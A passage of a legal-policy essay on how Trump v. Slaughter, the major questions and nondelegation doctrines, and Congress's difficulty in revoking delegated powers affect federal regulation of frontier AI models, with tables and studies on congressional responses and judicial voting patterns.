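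Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now look vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. A new commission that licensed AI models would have no such history, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal.

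Justice Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but warned about its consequences. Congress had given independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law, and these powers "have just been reassigned to the President". He thought combining them would make them more dangerous. A business that had fallen out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a new rule from a second and a prosecution for a crime defined by a third. Gorsuch saw "only two ways forward": let Presidents exercise all these powers or enforce the Constitution's limits on them. His tools for enforcing those limits included the nondelegation and major questions doctrines. The libertarian magazine Reason published much the same argument the next day.

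In *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, environmental law scholar Dan Farber (2026) agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse, but rejects Gorsuch's solution.

Congress has other remedies. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* proposes stronger job protection for career officials, including a government-wide limit of 1 percent on positions whose holders the President can dismiss at will. That could protect a government scientist who reported an unwelcome test result for a favored company's model. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority of an agency's members to approve its actions. A five-member AI commission, with no more than three members from one party, might need four votes to withdraw a model. The President could still fire members who disagreed with him, but he would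 need the Senate to confirm their replacements. However, such a commission might act too slowly in an emergency.

*Slaughter* also changes less for AI than Gorsuch's argument suggests. The President could already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the letter to Anthropic, and the main emergency statutes give power to the President himself. For AI, the ruling mainly takes away an option Congress might have chosen, which was to create a regulator whose leaders the President couldn't dismiss at will.

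A more serious objection to Gorsuch's solution is that the doctrines are weakest where the President's power over AI is strongest. Three justices would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs statutes, and neither doctrine restrains an official who only asks a developer to delay a release. Courts that apply the doctrines strictly could therefore block a public licensing rule with written criteria and a right of appeal, but leave informal pressure unchecked. The President might then keep most of his influence over developers despite having less formal power.

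### Taking a power back

At oral argument in the tariff case in November 2025, the government's lawyer told the justices that Congress could amend the emergency statute if it disliked what the President had done. Justice Gorsuch replied that Congress had a "serious retrieval problem" because the President could veto the amendment, a point he later made in his opinion. Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can preserve a power that everyone else in Congress wants to end. Gorsuch called this a "one-way ratchet", and Justice Barrett raised the same concern.

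A president can veto a resolution that would undo his own action. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency stayed in force. In 2023 both chambers voted to reject President Biden's student-loan plan, and he vetoed that resolution too. The Supreme Court struck the plan down three weeks later, reaching the result that a majority in Congress had voted for.

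Amar, a law professor who had filed a brief against the tariffs, finds Gorsuch's argument compelling in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) because the President both receives the power and can veto a bill to take it back. *Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich 2026) answers the objection that every statute is hard to repeal by arguing that delegations to the President are different, since no one else who receives power from Congress has that veto. When Congress delegates to courts, states or private bodies, taking the power back still requires a new law, but the President has less reason to block it.

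Diedrich, a Washington lawyer, wants judges to consider how hard a delegated power would be for Congress to recover, along with how clearly Congress defined it and whether it involves criminal law. He does not conclude that they should strike down every delegation to the President, although powers given to the President or a cabinet secretary are the hardest to recover. Independent agencies used to reduce the problem, but Diedrich expected the Court to remove their protections, and it did so in *Slaughter*.

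The best remedy is an expiry date. The 150-day limit on import surcharges, for instance, ends a surcharge unless Congress extends it. But Congress has little control over an emergency that lasts until Congress passes a resolution ending it, because the President can veto the resolution.

Lawfare argues that Congress can resist a President even when he threatens a veto. Its most obvious tool is control over spending, which Gorsuch conceded might help in the tariff case, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A President's veto of a budget cannot produce funds that Congress has refused. Withholding money would work fairly well against a licensing office that needed hundreds of expert staff, unless Congress let the office fund itself with fees from developers. It would hardly work against an export order, because issuing one takes little more than writing a letter.

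Congress does have trouble taking back powers it has delegated, but that is a better argument for temporary powers than for judges refusing powers altogether. If an AI licensing law expired after five years, a President who wanted to keep it would need Congress to renew it and could not preserve it with a veto. Legal Theory Blog's *Walker on Delegation and Independent Judgment* (2026) summarizes a similar proposal by Christopher Walker of the University of Michigan, who wants Congress to reauthorize agencies' powers regularly. He argues that Presidents use old statutes for new problems in ways that the present Congress would not approve. However, a useful power can lapse under this approach simply because Congress is busy or divided.

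### Which decisions belong to Congress

Technical experts have no special authority to decide which AI risks society should accept. Gorsuch thinks such choices belong to a legislature that represents the whole country. In the tariff case, he wrote that "the deliberative nature of the legislative process was the whole point of its design" (quoted in Sippey, *In Gorsuch’s Homage to Legislative Power, a Subtle Reproach*, 2026). A law that needs the support of many factions is also harder for the next President to reverse than a regulation.

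But an elected Congress may decide that an agency should handle the problem. If it passes a law giving the Commerce Department broad discretion over AI models, a judge who strikes down that law is overruling the legislature while claiming to protect it. This objection is very strong against a stricter nondelegation doctrine, which applies even when everyone agrees about what Congress wanted. It is weaker against the major questions doctrine, because the parties in major questions cases dispute whether Congress granted the power.

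*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive* (Froomkin, 2024) proposes a compromise in which courts would limit broad delegations to the President but let Congress delegate freely to administrative agencies, on the grounds that only delegations to the President threaten Congress's control over lawmaking. *Slaughter* makes that distinction harder to maintain, since a President who can fire an agency's leaders can usually get the decision he wants.

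Limits on delegation need not favor deregulation. *Toward a Non-Delegation Doctrine That (Even) Progressives Could Like* argues that an agency with broad discretion is just as likely to do nothing as to regulate well. If a law provides that the Secretary "may" restrict dangerous models, a Secretary who dislikes regulation can leave them unrestricted. If courts pushed Congress to be more specific, it might write that the Secretary "shall" test every model above a threshold.

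### Whether Congress can keep up

Ramanathan and Snead (2025) argue that the major questions doctrine will worsen "policy drift", in which rules stay the same while the world changes. Congress passes fewer laws than it used to, while technology changes quickly. An agency could adapt an old statute to a new problem, but under the doctrine courts treat the novelty of that use as a reason to reject it. AI is an obvious example, because every federal power over frontier models comes from a statute written before they existed.

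Defenders of the doctrine reply that Congress will act if courts stop agencies from acting for it. The record after agencies' best-known defeats is mixed:

| Rejected agency action | What Congress did afterward |
|---|---|
| Excusing telephone companies from filing rates, 1994 | Gave the agency power to waive such rules in 1996 |
| Tobacco regulation, 2000 | Gave the agency power over tobacco in 2009 |
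| Eviction moratorium, 2021 | Granted no new power |
| Workplace vaccine rule, 2022 | Granted no new power |
| Clean Power Plan, 2022 | Subsidized clean energy within weeks, but did not restore the power |
| Student-loan cancellation, 2023 | Granted no new power |

Congress sometimes stays silent because many of its members oppose giving an agency a power, rather than because it is too slow. The Senate had voted 52–48 against the vaccine rule a month before the Court blocked it, and both chambers had rejected the student-loan plan before the Court struck it down. The tobacco case is more troubling because Congress eventually told the Food and Drug Administration to reissue most of the restrictions that the Court had rejected, but the country went nine years without them.

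Even the quicker response in the telephone case took about 20 months. The largest AI training runs would become about 15 times bigger in that time at the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI has estimated. Congress can move faster when its members agree. It passed the 2024 TikTok law about seven weeks after the bill was introduced, though lawmakers had argued about the app for years. It also fixed the horse racing law within weeks after the Fifth Circuit ruled against it. Both bills dealt with a narrow problem, whereas the AI bills would create whole systems of testing and enforcement.

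Congress may not become more productive if courts enforce these limits strictly. Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, law professors at the University of Chicago, agree with Gorsuch that a weak Congress is a serious defect in American democracy. But in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Huq & Ginsburg on Congressional Power*, 2026), they argue that a revived nondelegation doctrine would not address the most likely causes, which are how Congress organizes its work and the electoral incentives its members face. If they are right, a ruling against an agency regulating AI would leave the decision with legislators who still had little reason to make it.

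### Whether judges gain the power agencies lose

If a judge decides that a question is major and that Congress was not clear enough, the judge can block a policy that an elected President supports. Critics say this moves power to the least democratic branch. Just Security criticizes Gorsuch's *Slaughter* opinion on this ground, and Balls & Strikes, a progressive legal site, argues that the Court has reserved the right to stop any presidential action its Republican justices dislike. They have reason to worry, because the test for a major question is so loose.

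These limits give judges a veto over an agency's AI rules but not the rest of the agency's power. A judge can reject a license requirement but cannot write a better one or choose which models to ban. Congress can correct a major questions ruling more easily than a nondelegation ruling, because after a nondelegation ruling the justices would have to decide whether the new statute settled enough of the policy.

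### How judges have voted

Existing studies mostly cover the Biden years. In a June 2023 count of 21 lower-court cases (Blackstone Today, 2023), judges ruled in line with the party of the President who appointed them in 16. Democratic appointees upheld Biden administration actions in nine of these, and Republican appointees struck them down in seven. If each case had been a coin toss, 16 or more matches would occur about once in 75 times.

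Brunstein (2024) found that most outcomes in cases about Biden's policies matched the judge's party. She concluded that the lower courts did not apply a single version of the major questions doctrine and that judges seemed to choose among its factors at their discretion. Schmoyer (2024), in *“Major” Challenges for Lower Courts*, also describes lower courts applying the doctrine inconsistently since *West Virginia v. EPA*.

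Few court cases involve the major questions doctrine. Bloomberg Law's *Major Questions Doctrine Hands Power to Judges After Chevron* counted 38 in the lower courts at a time when the Supreme Court had applied the doctrine in four. Federal agencies issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year, so few rules are challenged under it. But a count of lawsuits leaves out the rules that agencies never issue because their lawyers expect to lose, and an AI license requirement could easily be one of those.

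The match between judges' votes and party does not prove that they were acting as partisans. Republican appointees may distrust broad agency power whoever is President, and challengers often file in courts where they expect sympathetic judges. Data from a single Democratic administration cannot separate these explanations. The New Republic pointed out that none of the Supreme Court's major questions rulings had involved Trump's first term, and doubted that this was because his agencies had been more careful about the law. That looked like good evidence of bias until the Court heard a case in which a Republican President claimed broad power.

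The tariff case is the best test so far of whether judges apply these doctrines to both parties. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had predicted that both doctrines could restrain the right as well as the left, and three Republican appointees did use the major questions doctrine against Trump. Reason's *Gorsuch Blasts Thomas, Alito, and Kavanaugh for Favoring Trump's Illegal Tariffs* (2026) noted that the other three voted for him. Vladeck, in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*, calls those dissenters inconsistent because they had rejected Biden's student-loan plan, which rested on a statute just as closely tied to national security. Commentators on the right call the Democratic appointees inconsistent for accepting Biden's plan and rejecting Trump's tariffs. Partisanship alone explains every vote except those of Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett.

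The lower courts may behave differently. Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, studied challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies. Trump's lower-court appointees were twice as likely to vote for the government as those of other Republican Presidents, who voted much like Democratic appointees. Judges aged 55 or younger accounted for almost all the difference, and Klerman suggests that hopes of promotion may influence them. The findings suggest that the outcome of a challenge to a Trump administration AI order could depend heavily on which judge hears it, although the cases studied were not major questions cases. A better study would follow the same judges' major questions votes under Presidents of both parties.

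### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about these doctrines often make different predictions about what Congress would do after an agency loses in court. If Congress would pass an AI law within a few months, strict review would do little harm and produce a more legitimate rule. If it would take nine years, as with tobacco, strict review would amount to a decision not to regulate. The December 2026 bills will provide some evidence, although a failed vote could mean either that Congress cannot act or that it does not want these controls.

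The two sides also disagree about which mistake is harder to undo. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, no court or agency can recall every copy. But if a President obtains a power over AI releases with no end date, later Presidents may keep it for decades, even if most of Congress objects. Nobody has good estimates of how likely either mistake is, and the government and Anthropic could not even agree on how dangerous the Fable jailbreak was.

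The evidence best supports requiring clear authorization when an official uses an old statute to create a lasting domestic licensing system. Congress would find such a system hard to end, but could still create one by law if a court blocked it. The case for requiring clear authorization is weaker for a short emergency order that a court can review quickly, because the order expires by itself and waiting could cause severe harm. Courts have even less reason to strike down a new AI statute for delegating too much when Congress has named the danger, defined the power and set an expiry date.
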